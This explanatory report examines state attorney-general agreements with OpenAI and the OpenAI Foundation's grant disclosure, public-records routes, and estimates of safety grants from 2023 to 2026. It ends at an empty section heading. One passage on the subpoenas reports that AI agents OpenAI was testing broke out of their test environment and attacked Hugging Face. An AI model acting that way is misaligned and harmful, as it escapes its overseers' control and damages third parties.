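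A private person can ask California's attorney general for permission to sue on the state's behalf, as a "relator". The attorney general turned down such a request from Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival AI company, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), a filing in Musk's lawsuit against the company.

An attorney general can stop directors from misusing charitable money, but normally can't choose between lawful grants. If the Foundation's directors paid $1 billion to a company that one of them owned and got nothing of value in return, the attorney general could sue to recover the money. If they put almost all of the $25 billion into health, an attorney general who preferred AI resilience would have little legal basis to object, because both uses fit the mission.

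### What the California memorandum requires

In the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object to the recapitalization in return for OpenAI's promises. The San Francisco Superior Court handles disputes, and the agreement lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it.

Most of its 28 paragraphs deal with control of the company. For example, they protect the Foundation's right to appoint the company's directors and the powers of the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model. Four relate in some way to grants.

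**Free staff and services (paragraph 13).** The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge, under a separate Support and Services Agreement. These can include employees, research, AI models and software tools. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

Donated help could make grants cheaper to run, but the Foundation's tax return leaves out its value. The Foundation could also ask OpenAI engineers to assess safety proposals, but they would then be judging research that might embarrass their employer.

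Paragraph 17 requires the company to publish "fully public reports at least annually that demonstrate its progress toward its mission". Delaware law requires only a report to stockholders every two years. The Fletcher School describes a yearly public report as a general duty of public benefit corporations, but for a Delaware company like OpenAI the duty comes from these agreements. The paragraph covers the company, not the Foundation, so a report on products and safety tests could satisfy it without mentioning any grants.

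Paragraph 18 of the memorandum requires members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee to be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the company to be available every quarter. OpenAI must also work with the office on an agenda and give it "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". The memorandum defines "OpenAI" as the nonprofit together with its subsidiaries, so Bonta's office could reasonably ask for a list of grants under this paragraph. But the paragraph doesn't require OpenAI to provide such a list unprompted, or to put anything in writing.

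**Notice of major changes (paragraph 19).** The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of these:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the mission in the company's charter
- a charter amendment that weakens the Foundation's Class N shares, the special shares that let it appoint directors
- a move of either headquarters out of California

Bonta's office can hire experts to review these changes at the Foundation's expense. The list does not include selling ordinary shares to raise money for grants, so the Foundation could sell $10 billion of stock without giving notice under this paragraph, as long as the sale did not change who controlled the company.

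### What the memorandum leaves out

The memorandum doesn't require the Foundation to report its grants, spend a minimum amount or set aside any share for AI safety. Its references to safety concern the company's own models, not research by outsiders.

The memorandum also doesn't mention the $25 billion commitment, which OpenAI announced the next day. Under paragraph 25, the memorandum contains all the terms, and no other understanding on the subject is binding. If the Foundation dropped the commitment, Bonta would therefore find it hard to argue that the Foundation had broken this agreement.

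Paragraph 6 comes closest to a spending rule. It requires the board to make sure that the nonprofit carries out its charitable purpose. An attorney general could argue that a charity with $167 billion that made no grants was failing to do that. The Foundation could reply that it carries out its purpose mainly by controlling the company.

If the Foundation gave $2 billion to medical research and nothing to AI safety in 2027, it would not violate the memorandum. Bonta's office could find out by asking at the next meeting, but the public might have to wait for the tax return, which could be due as late as November 2028.

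The Foundation can't easily turn its shares into cash, and a quota for safety would limit the board's judgment about what to fund. These are plausible reasons for leaving out a minimum, but they don't explain why the Foundation has no duty to report its grants, since reporting them would have been almost no burden.

### Delaware's Statement of No Objection

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued her Statement of No Objection on 28 October 2025, after a review of just over a year. Her office hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. One of her aims was to ensure that the nonprofit was treated fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology.

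Her press release lists eight commitments, none of which concerns grants. They include nonprofit control, free access to the company's technology and staff, and advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The press release doesn't mention the yearly report or the meetings, but the Statement covers both, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan. The group matched paragraphs 13, 17, 18 and 19 of California's agreement to paragraphs 11, 15, 16 and 17 of Delaware's. The main differences are that only California's agreement requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state and recognizes that the nonprofit holds charitable assets there.

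The comparison covers every provision except standard contract terms and the right to hire experts. It has no entry for grant reports, minimum spending or safety funding, so Delaware does not seem to fill the gaps in California's agreement.

### The first mission report

The company's first public report was due by late October 2026, counting from the recapitalization. Not For Private Gain found no report in early September. None seems to have appeared by early December either, although one posted without an announcement would be easy to miss.

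That doesn't necessarily put the company in breach. The memorandum requires a report "at least annually" but doesn't give a start date, so OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of 2026, or that a report on a full year takes time to prepare. A delay of a few weeks wouldn't be serious. But this is one of the few promises in the memorandum that the public can check without help from the attorney general, so a long delay would be a reason to doubt that OpenAI is keeping the others.

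Not For Private Gain has listed eight topics it wants the report to cover, including how the Safety and Security Committee has used its powers, what staff and money the committee has, and whether the Foundation would keep control after a stock market listing. The group expects the Foundation's giving to feature prominently, because OpenAI has been more willing to discuss it than any other part of the nonprofit's work. It wants OpenAI to explain whether the money is moving fast enough and going to the best opportunities.

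Anyone looking for safety grants in the report would need to check whether each figure describes the company's spending or the charity's. If the company reports that it spent $500 million on safety, most of that would probably be the cost of its own researchers and computing. OpenAI also mixed the company's work with the charity's in its 2024 tax return, and readers would be even more likely to miss this in a report by the company.

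### The letters and subpoenas that have become public

Bonta's office published the memorandum, but very little is public about what OpenAI has done under it. Not For Private Gain reported in September that neither the Support and Services Agreement nor any information about the meetings was public. It also could not find the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval rights.

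Most of the published letters come from critics. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged both offices to reject the restructuring. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) grades the company's first year under the agreement, and the campaigners behind it wrote to Bonta in May 2026 to complain that the board structure lacked safeguards for independent oversight.

On 15 May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers sent Bonta a 13-page letter defending the restructuring. It was leaked to the newsletter Obsolete, which described it in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit's new stake would provide resources for programs that spread the benefits of AI to many communities.

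The lawyers also wrote that the nonprofit would have access to the company's technology, personnel and "liquidity", meaning ready cash. The cash would have been valuable to a charity that had little of its own. But paragraph 13 of the memorandum, signed five months later, lists staff, research, models and tools and doesn't mention cash. It does refer to "resources", which the Foundation could argue includes money, but Bonta did not get a clear promise of it.

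A lawsuit also gives the public some idea of how OpenAI responds when Bonta's office demands information. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Bonta opened an investigation and, at the end of September, announced an investigative subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. He sued on 16 November. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages.

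OpenAI disputes the case. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and that the lawsuit singled out one company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations. But if the complaint describes the subpoenas accurately, the office can't expect much from paragraph 18, which calls only for "timely information" and has no deadline or penalty.

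### Asking the two offices for records

Public-records laws let outsiders request documents that the attorneys general hold. These laws don't cover the Foundation's own files, because the Foundation is not a government agency.

In California, any person or organization can make a request under the Public Records Act, wherever they live and without giving a reason. The attorney general's office has 10 days to decide whether it has records it must release, and it can take another 14 in unusual cases. Sending the records can take much longer. A requester who is refused can sue, and the office normally pays their legal fees if they win.

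Delaware's Freedom of Information Act gives the state's citizens the right to request public records, and agencies can refuse requests from anyone else. The US Supreme Court upheld a similar limit in Virginia's law in 2013. Someone from another state can ask a Delaware resident to send the request. The agency then has 15 business days to respond.

A request for "all communications with OpenAI" would be slow and easy to refuse. These are better targets in California:

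| Record | Why the office might hold it | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Notices of major changes | Paragraph 19 requires them | There may not be any yet |
| Agendas and papers for meetings | Paragraph 18 provides for the meetings | The office may treat them as part of an investigation |
| The contract on the Safety and Security Committee's approval rights | Paragraph 9 requires OpenAI to send it promptly | OpenAI may claim that it contains business secrets |
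| Bills for outside experts | The Foundation repays them under paragraph 20 | The office may black out details that reveal legal advice |
| Lists of approved or paid grants | The office could have asked for them | No paragraph requires OpenAI to send them |

The bills may be the easiest to get. Even with the details removed, the dates and amounts would suggest whether the office had reviewed a major transaction. A request for the Support and Services Agreement is less likely to succeed than one for the committee contract, because the memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to send the agreement to the attorney general. Requests should include both "OpenAI Foundation" and its former name, "OpenAI, Inc.", since older files may have only the former name.

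California's public records law has an exemption for investigations by the attorney general's office, and that exemption can still apply after an investigation ends. The Hugging Face investigation makes the office more likely to use it. The state can also withhold records it prepared for a pending lawsuit. Neither exemption fits the agenda of a routine meeting about grants well, so a narrow request for such an agenda may have a better chance. The office could still invoke a general exemption that applies when the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure.

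Delaware also exempts investigatory files, along with confidential business information. In October 2025 the Delaware Department of Justice (2025) upheld the state police's refusal to release logs and call summaries because they belonged to investigatory files. Jennings's office could make the same argument about documents from its review of the recapitalization. Someone refused records by a state agency normally has to petition the chief deputy attorney general before going to court, and in this case that official would be ruling on a refusal by their own office.

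Court files may be more useful than either law. The best evidence of how the Safety and Security Committee uses its powers comes from the trial in Musk's lawsuit, where the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Bonta's case could also produce public filings about the Foundation, which is a defendant along with the company, according to The Vanguard USA. But the lawsuit reportedly rests on public nuisance and unfair competition law, so the filings may contain little about grants.

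### Is the agreement too weak?

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony has since weakened that claim, but it doesn't show how long the delays lasted or what caused them.

The concern about overlap between the two boards is harder to answer. The memorandum required one more director to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. OpenAI met this condition on 9 September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, his appointment brought the number of Foundation-only directors to two out of 11. The other nine have duties to both organizations.

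The Foundation's control is also limited. Not For Private Gain pointed out in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that a two-thirds vote of the company's shareholders can remove directors too, although the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

The Eyes on OpenAI coalition wanted a much bigger change. It asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to an independent nonprofit, as happened with the health insurer Blue Cross of California in the 1990s, when two foundations received more than $3 billion in stock, according to LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. Judith Bell, a coalition member, said in the article that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in OpenAI's arrangement.

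Independence matters a lot for safety grants. Not For Private Gain warned that OpenAI might be biased against technical research that could expose risks in its own models, since the findings could cost it money. The memorandum's main protection against this bias is yearly training on directors' duties for people who sit on both boards, given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

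The group also worries that the Foundation will pay for things the company would otherwise have funded. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft were also founding partners, but they appeared to be contributing company money. The memorandum has no rule against this kind of substitution.

The attorneys general can reasonably reply that they still have oversight. Bonta said in his October 2025 statement that the concessions would ensure charitable assets served their intended purpose, and he promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI. Jennings warned that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Both also keep their general powers over charities. The memorandum expressly reserves Bonta's rights, so he can ask about grants whether or not it mentions them.

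Even Not For Private Gain says the offices may supervise OpenAI more closely, since they now have specific promises to enforce and regular meetings to attend. Bonta's lawsuit shows he is willing to take OpenAI to court, although it concerns cyberattacks, not the use of charitable money.

The agreement therefore protects the Foundation's control much better than it shows how the Foundation uses its wealth. Bonta's office can find that out through its other powers, but the public can't. The office could fix this without a new agreement by asking for a list of approved and paid grants before each meeting with the Foundation's directors, and publishing it.

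## What the OpenAI Foundation publishes on its own

The OpenAI Foundation's tax return for 2026 may not appear until November 2027. Until then, the main source on its recent grants is its own website. The Foundation has named hundreds of community groups it supports but has published far less about AI resilience, the program most likely to include safety grants. On 1 June 2026, Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants and would share them soon. Six months later, only one recipient seems to have published the amount of its grant, which is for detecting disease outbreaks.

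### What each announcement contains

The Foundation doesn't seem to have a searchable list of its grants. It posts an announcement for each program, and the details vary:

| Announcement | Total | Recipients | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| People-First AI Fund, December 2025 | $40.5 million | 208, by name | Unrestricted |
| People-First AI Fund, June 2026 | $9.5 million | 6, by name | A short description of each |
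| AI resilience, June 2026 | More than $130 million | None | Four broad areas |
| Public Data for Health, September 2026 | More than $125 million | "A few examples" | A short description of each example |
| People-First AI Fund, October 2026 | $50 million | 163, by name | Unrestricted, with profiles of some groups |

The biggest omission in the People-First announcements is the size of each grant. In June the OpenAI Foundation described what each of the six groups would do but not how much each would get. The average is about $1.6 million, but the grants could vary widely. For example, Dollar For, which helps patients get their hospital bills forgiven, might have received $500,000 or $4 million. The OpenAI Foundation's October profiles don't give individual amounts either, and the average for those grants is about $307,000.

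The Foundation also publishes few payment dates. In December 2025 it said it would pay out the first $40.5 million by the end of the year, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Foundation to Disburse $40.5 Million in Grants to Nonprofits*. Its 2025 return lists $41 million in grants, which is consistent with that plan, but an accrual-basis return could show the same total if some of the money had been paid in January. The Foundation also said it would announce the other $9.5 million "within months", and did so about six months later. In June it gave no payment dates for that money or for the resilience grants.

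Recipient names on the website won't always match those on the tax return. One of the June recipients, the Manton Center for Orphan Disease Research, is part of Boston Children's Hospital, so Schedule I will probably name the hospital.

Some grantees will also pass money on to organizations that the Foundation's lists don't name. The Foundation opened applications for its 2026 round to some community foundations and regrantors, according to its *Committing to communities*. The October grantees include the American Journalism Project, which invests in a network of local newsrooms. A newsroom that receives some of this money through the project won't be on the Foundation's list.

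The Foundation publishes one figure that Form 990 doesn't require, the number of applicants. Nearly 3,000 organizations applied in the first open call, and about 7 percent of them got a grant in December 2025.

The health and jobs programs are bigger than the community fund. In April 2026 the Foundation announced its first $100 million for life sciences, beginning with Alzheimer's disease. In September it announced more than $125 million in additional funding for open scientific datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026, *Public Data for Health*). One example is OpenADMET, which will build public data on how the body absorbs drugs. In late May the Foundation announced $250 million for its work on jobs and the economy. That sounds more like a program budget than a set of grants, so it is probably better read as a pledge.

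Joint programs can cause double counting. In the autumn the Rockefeller Foundation announced a $50 million partnership with the OpenAI Foundation to help cities use AI in public services. That total is for the whole partnership, so crediting all of it to the OpenAI Foundation could overstate its giving.

The Foundation has announced about $665 million since April, excluding the cities partnership. TMTPost reported that it approved $1 billion over roughly the same period. If so, about a third of the approved money doesn't appear in these announcements, or more if the Foundation hasn't yet awarded all of the jobs money. Some of the difference could be funding for work that the Foundation announced in September on forecasting for small farmers and on voice technology. The rest could be grants that it hasn't announced.

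### The 130 million dollar resilience round

In March, Observer reported that the Foundation would release more information on specific resilience programs in the following months. In June, Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was still "working to finalize" the resilience grants, so their $130 million total was provisional. He didn't name any recipients or say how many grants there were.

On 1 October, the "Read the latest" link under AI Resilience on the OpenAI Foundation's home page still led to Zaremba's June essay. The six newest posts covered voice technology, health data, farming, recruitment, civil society and Paul Christiano's appointment to the board. No list of resilience grants seems to have appeared by early December.

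The best information about the round comes from a recipient. In the summer SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, announced a $17.2 million grant from the Foundation for its Detection team, which reads the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. Unlike ordinary tests, which look for known threats, this method can detect unknown pathogens, including ones engineered to avoid detection.

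SecureBio plans to do three main things with the money over a year:

- cut the time from taking a sample to getting a usable result from fourteen days to three
- raise its average weekly output to 80 billion read pairs (a read pair is two short stretches of genetic code from the same fragment)
- extend its nasal swab program to three more cities

SecureBio's announcement doesn't link the grant to the $130 million round, but the grant is probably part of it. The work closely matches Zaremba's description of bio-resilience, and the Foundation was still considering the grant in April, which fits a round that it was finalizing in June. If the grant is part of the round, it accounts for about 13 percent of the total, and at least $113 million still has no publicly named recipient.

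SecureBio's $17.2 million grant isn't a safety grant in the narrow sense, because the detection system it funds would catch a natural outbreak in the same way as an engineered one. SecureBio also has an AI team that tests whether new models could help someone make a biological weapon. That work would count as AI safety, but SecureBio says the Foundation's money can be used only for Detection. Someone who knew only the recipient and the amount could easily mistake the grant for a safety grant.

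Other recipients may have announced grants in newsletters or on social media, where they are easy to miss. The OpenAI Foundation's March plan for model safety mentioned independent testing, industry standards and basic research, so testing laboratories, standards bodies and university alignment groups are good places to look. British charities' annual accounts, which the regulator publishes, are also worth checking. Their notes often name large funders, so they could identify a recipient that Schedule F does not name.

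Searches also turn up grants from the company, which are easy to confuse with the Foundation's but don't belong in a count of them. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. Scientific American reported that the company also gave a grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative for a system that shares warnings about biological threats from AI.

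### What other funders publish

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is one of the largest funders of AI safety research. It gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its searchable grants database includes SecureBio.

Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* gives the recipient, the amount ($4,000,000), the award date (November 2024), the focus area (biosecurity) and a short description of the grant as general support over three years. Open Philanthropy's grant list also includes a $3,430,000 grant to SecureBio, and a reader can find both in about a minute. To find the OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio, a reader has to know that SecureBio has a newsletter.

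Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, said it had "recommended" the grant, because the money legally comes from other bodies. The law therefore does little to make it publish a list of grants under its own name.

The Gates Foundation must list its grants on Form 990-PF, and it also keeps a database that anyone can download as a spreadsheet. Each row has a grant number, the recipient and its location, the purpose, the month of the commitment, the length in months and the amount.

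360Giving, a British charity, publishes a standard set of column names and formats that hundreds of funders use to publish their grants. Its free search tool, GrantNav, covers all of these funders at once. The standard has ten required fields: the grant's identifier, title, description, date, currency and amount, and the name and official number of both the funder and the recipient. Funders can add other fields, including how much they have paid so far.

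| Field | Coefficient Giving | Gates Foundation | 360Giving standard | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Yes | Yes | Required | Depends on the program |
| Amount of each grant | Yes | Yes | Required | Mostly totals only |
| Award date | Month | Month | Required | Date of the announcement |
| Purpose | Yes | Yes | Required | Depends on the program |
| Length of grant | Often | Yes | Optional | Not usually |
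| Grant number | No | Yes | Required | No |
| Amount paid | No | No | Optional | No |

A grant number would have shown whether the Center for AI Safety's two payments of $333,333, in 2023 and 2024, were instalments of one grant.

The other funders also leave things out. Neither Coefficient Giving nor the Gates Foundation publishes payments in its database or names rejected applicants. Coefficient Giving can choose to omit a grant, and the Gates database generally covers grants but not contracts with consultants. Data published under the 360Giving standard also exclude any grant that a funder decides not to publish.

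Even so, the OpenAI Foundation could copy any of them with little effort. It must already have the recipient, amount, dates and purpose in each grant agreement. Some of its staff also know how this works. Jacob Trefethen, who runs its life sciences program, was a managing director at Coefficient Giving, according to Observer.

A column for the program area would be the most useful addition for counting safety grants. Coefficient Giving labels its AI safety grants "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", while SecureBio's grants come under biosecurity. The Foundation could similarly label its grants by Zaremba's four areas. Readers would still have to judge borderline cases, but they could immediately set aside the pandemic and hospital-security grants.

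### Reasons for publishing less

The Foundation doesn't seem to have explained why it hasn't named the resilience recipients. Funders usually withhold such details to protect recipients' security, to move quickly, or because contracts are unfinished.

Security is a concern for some of this work. A group that protects hospital networks might attract hackers if the Foundation announced a large grant to it, and a laboratory that works on dangerous pathogens might not want to advertise its equipment. But these risks are mainly a reason to leave out technical details. SecureBio, for example, published its name, grant amount and targets, and said it would hire outsiders to look for gaps in its system, without describing any gaps.

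The names of American recipients will also become public in 2027, when they appear in Schedule I. If the Foundation believes that naming a few recipients would endanger them even after a short delay, it could list the others and give a single total for the grants it left out, so that readers know how much is missing.

Listing a grant in a table row with five entries takes a few minutes, while a long explanation takes a lot of work. The argument for publishing less is that AI is moving fast, and a small team that spends a month writing web pages instead of making grants leaves a testing laboratory without money for that month. Open Philanthropy cut back on its detailed write-ups about a decade ago, partly because of the work involved, but kept publishing names and amounts.

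The Foundation's record is also evidence against this excuse. Applications for the 2026 People-First fund closed on 15 July, and within eleven weeks the Foundation had chosen 163 groups, posted their names and profiled several of them. It could surely do the same for the resilience round, which probably has far fewer recipients.

In June, unfinished contracts were a good reason to wait before naming recipients. If the Foundation had named a laboratory before signing, the laboratory might have hired people for a grant that later fell through. The Foundation would also have had less room to negotiate. Recipients may also want to announce their grants themselves, after telling their staff and existing donors.

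This reason no longer applies once both sides have signed. SecureBio announced its grant in the summer, so at least one contract was complete by then. TMTPost reported in December that the Foundation had already paid out several hundred million dollars across its programs, and some of that probably went to resilience. The Foundation could publish each grant within, say, 30 days of signing, without waiting for the slowest negotiation to finish.

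### Is voluntary disclosure good enough?

Voluntary publication has some advantages over the tax return. The Foundation can announce a grant the day it makes it, describe the project in plain language and name foreign recipients. The October profiles give more detail about what the groups do than a purpose field on Schedule I would.

The weakness of this disclosure is that the Foundation chooses what to publish. So far it has published the most about its least controversial grants, such as one to the Nashville Jazz Workshop to make its concert archive searchable. Safety grants are more sensitive because the recipients may criticize OpenAI's models and readers will notice which critics did not receive grants.

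That pattern doesn't prove that the Foundation is avoiding scrutiny, because resilience grants may simply take longer to announce. They are larger than the unrestricted grants from an open call, and the Foundation probably negotiates each one separately, while open-call recipients all get similar terms. This could plausibly explain a delay of a few months, but the explanation gets weaker as the delay grows.

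The best argument for publishing the safety grants in particular is that they could compromise the independence of groups that test OpenAI's models. SecureBio tests those models, and OpenAI paid for SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 in April. The Foundation, which controls OpenAI, now pays for SecureBio's detection work. A reader might reasonably worry that SecureBio will go easier on OpenAI in the hope of another grant.

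In response to this worry, SecureBio wrote that the grant "places no constraints" on what any part of the organization can research, publish or say, and that its AI team has separate leadership and budgets. That team also published serious criticisms of GPT-5.5's safeguards while the Foundation was still considering the grant. Readers can weigh these facts only because SecureBio disclosed the grant, and they can't do the same for a testing laboratory whose funding is unknown.

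None of the databases described above has a standard column for this kind of term. The Foundation could add one showing whether a grant limits what the recipient may publish and whether the recipient also tests the company's models. That would be more useful for AI safety than most fields other funders provide.

Announcements by recipients won't fully fill the gap. Some recipients will announce their grants because it helps them recruit staff or attract other donors. But a laboratory that fears looking too close to OpenAI has a reason to stay quiet, and its grant is the kind readers would want to know about.

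### Keeping dated copies

The Foundation can edit or delete its announcements at any time, often for good reasons, such as a grantee closing, returning the money or changing its name. But a reader who has only the current page can't tell what the Foundation changed.

In June the Foundation described jobs and the economy as one of its main programs. On 1 October its home page showed three "initial priority programs", and jobs was not among them. The three were life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. The omission may be only a design choice, but someone who saw only the October page wouldn't know to ask about it.

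Keeping a reliable copy takes a few minutes:

1. Save the page with the "Save Page Now" tool of the Wayback Machine, a free public archive that the nonprofit Internet Archive runs. The archive stamps each copy with the date and time.
2. Open the saved copy and check that it is complete. Lists that load only when a reader scrolls or clicks may be missing. For the October announcement, count the names and make sure there are 163.
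3. Save a PDF as well, and note the page's address and the date. The Internet Archive sometimes removes copies when a site's owner asks.
4. Save the page again every month, and whenever the Foundation announces a new program.
5. Compare the copies. The Wayback Machine has a "Changes" feature that highlights the differences between two versions.

The public copy is more convincing than the PDF in a dispute, because the person making the claim could have altered their own file. It also helps to save the same language version each time. The Malay version of the Foundation's June update has its subheading, byline and quotations in Malay and the rest in English, so comparing it with the English page would show differences that are only translations.

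Zaremba's essay, the Foundation's home page and SecureBio's announcement are the pages on the resilience grants worth saving now. If the Foundation later publishes a list of recipients, the saved copies will show when it appeared and whether the total still matches the $130 million from June. The Foundation's email updates on its programs and grant opportunities are also worth signing up for, because it can't edit a message after it has arrived.

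## An estimate of safety grants from 2023 to 2026

From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit gave an estimated $6.6 million to $9.2 million to AI safety. The range depends mostly on how broadly safety is defined, and partly on a 2025 figure that is still rough. At least two-thirds of the money was given in 2024. For 2026, the best public figure is the $130 million or more in AI resilience grants that the Foundation was finalizing in June, but the Foundation hasn't published how much of that is for the safety of AI models.

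The grants from 2023 and 2024 don't count toward the $25 billion commitment, which came later. But those two years have complete grant lists, so they are best for testing an estimation method.

### The method

1. **List the grants.** For 2023 and 2024, copy every row from the lists in Form 990. For 2025, start from the reported total. For 2026, use announcements.
2. **Confirm who paid.** Only money from the nonprofit counts. Grants from the company go in a separate tally.
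3. **Find the final recipient.** If the nonprofit paid a regrantor, look for the organizations that the regrantor paid, but count the money once.
4. **Classify the purpose.** Decide whether the grant fits the narrow definition, only the wide one, or neither.
5. **Assign the year.** Use the year in which the nonprofit recorded the grant, or for 2026 the year in which the Foundation announced or approved it.

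A grant fits the narrow definition if its stated purpose makes it a safety grant in the sense used so far. It fits the wide definition if it could plausibly belong to one of the four areas of the AI resilience program, even though the program didn't exist before 2026. Model safety is the hardest area to apply, because Zaremba describes it as covering whether models are "truthful, reliable, and aligned with human intent". A lot of research on how AI systems ought to behave could fit that description without being mainly about harm.

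The economic effects of AI are outside both definitions here, because the Foundation runs that work as a separate program.

### 2023: one clear safety grant

OpenAI reported $2,641,712 in grants for 2023, including the foreign and individual grants that some databases omit.

| Recipient | Stated purpose | Amount | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Research to ensure AI Safety | $333,333 | Narrow |
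| Duke University | Research AI Morality | $333,333 | Wide only |
| Harvard College | Democratic AI Inputs Grant | $110,000 | Wide only |
| University of Illinois Foundation | Inclusive.AI Gifts | $110,000 | Wide only |
| University of Michigan | Democratic AI Processes Grant | $110,000 | Wide only |
| University of Washington | Democratic AI Inputs Grant | $108,000 | Wide only |
| Energize AI | Democratic AI Inputs Grant | $106,000 | Wide only |
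| Institute for Meaning Alignment | Democratic Fine-tuning Grant | $104,000 | Wide only |
| AI to Benefit People | Democratic AI Inputs Grant | $100,000 | Wide only |
| Foreign organizations (four grants, no names) | AI Research | $288,000 | Wide only |
| One individual in the US | Research Grants for AI Systems | $106,000 | Wide only |
| One individual in East Asia | Democratic AI Inputs Grant | $38,046 | Wide only |
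| New York University | Ethics & Journalism Grant | $395,000 | Neither |
| Operation HOPE | Research AI Economic Opportunity | $250,000 | Neither |
| Khan Academy | Khanmigo for School Districts | $100,000 | Neither |
| Creative Commons | Research Support | $50,000 | Neither |

The sums are:

- Narrow: $333,333, or 13 percent of the year's grants
- Wide: $1,846,712, or 70 percent
- Neither: $795,000

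The gap between 13 and 70 percent comes mostly from the "democratic inputs" grants, which let members of the public help set rules for AI systems. These grants total $1,180,046 together with the foreign grants and the US individual's grant, which probably came from the same program.

These grants count only under the wide definition because their purpose entries don't mention harm. A public process for choosing an AI system's rules can address harmful behaviour, but it can just as easily settle how a chatbot should talk about politics or religion, where the issue is whose views it reflects. There is still a reasonable case for the narrow definition, since setting rules is a form of oversight and some of the rules would presumably forbid harmful behaviour. Including these grants would raise the narrow figure to about $1.5 million.

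The Duke grant is harder to classify because the tax form describes its purpose in only three words. Research on AI and morality could mean teaching a model to recognize when an action would hurt someone, or predicting how people judge moral dilemmas.

The wide figure excludes Khan Academy's grant, which supported its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in school districts. The resilience program plans to fund independent research on how AI affects young people, and putting a tutor in schools isn't research. Including the grant would add $100,000.

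### 2024: the two definitions agree

For 2024, OpenAI listed 22 grants, all to American organizations.

| Recipient | Stated purpose | Amount | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meridian Prime | AI Safety Fund | $1,000,000 | Narrow |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Superalignment Research Grant | $950,000 | Narrow |
| University of California, Berkeley | Superalignment Research Grant | $950,000 | Narrow |
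| Stanford University | Superalignment Research Grant | $524,000 | Narrow |
| Harvard University | Superalignment Research Grant | $518,000 | Narrow |
| Princeton University | Superalignment Research Grant | $420,000 | Narrow |
| Center for AI Safety | Research to ensure AI Safety | $333,333 | Narrow |
| EleutherAI | Superalignment Research Grant | $250,000 | Narrow |
| Toyota Technological Institute, Chicago | Superalignment Research Grant | $230,000 | Narrow |
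| University of Virginia | Superalignment Research Grant | $200,000 | Narrow |
| University of Texas at Austin | Superalignment Research Grant | $180,000 | Narrow |
| University of Michigan | Superalignment Research Grant | $170,000 | Narrow |
| Cornell University | Superalignment Research Grant | $150,000 | Narrow |
| University of Pennsylvania | Superalignment Research Grant | $150,000 | Narrow |
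| Washington University in St. Louis | Superalignment Research Grant | $133,000 | Narrow |
| University of Michigan | Superalignment Research Grant | $102,000 | Narrow |
| Operation HOPE | Research AI Economic Opportunity | $500,000 | Neither |
| Turnio | LLMs for Education/Health/Economics | $500,000 | Neither |
| Benefits Data Trust | OpenAI Economic Opportunity Prize | $100,000 | Neither |
| Digital Green Foundation | AI Small Scale Farming | $100,000 | Neither |
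| Khan Academy | Khanmigo for School Districts | $100,000 | Neither |
| Recidiviz | OpenAI Foundation Day Grant | $50,000 | Neither |

The 14 superalignment rows come to $4,927,000. Adding the Center for AI Safety and the AI Safety Fund brings the narrow total to $6,260,333, or 82 percent of the year's $7,610,333. The wide total is the same, because none of the other six grants, which add up to $1,350,000, was for pandemic defence, cybersecurity or research on young people.

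A few judgments could move the figure:

| Change | Total for 2024 |
|---|---|
| Leave out the AI Safety Fund, because its final recipients are uncertain | $5,260,333 |
| Leave out the superalignment grants | $1,333,333 |
| Add the two grants on economic opportunity | $6,860,333 |

The estimate includes the superalignment grants because the definition goes by what a grant is meant to do, and keeping very capable AI under human control is a clear case of preventing harm by AI systems. Alignment research also helps a company sell its products, since a model that reliably does what people intend is a better product as well as a safer one. The money went to universities and one nonprofit research group, EleutherAI, whose researchers can normally publish what they find.

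The yearly figures also depend slightly on the year to which a grant is assigned. If the Center for AI Safety's two payments are parts of a single $1 million award made in 2023, assigning the whole award to that year would raise the narrow figure for 2023 to $1 million and lower the 2024 figure to about $5.9 million.

### Who paid for the superalignment awards

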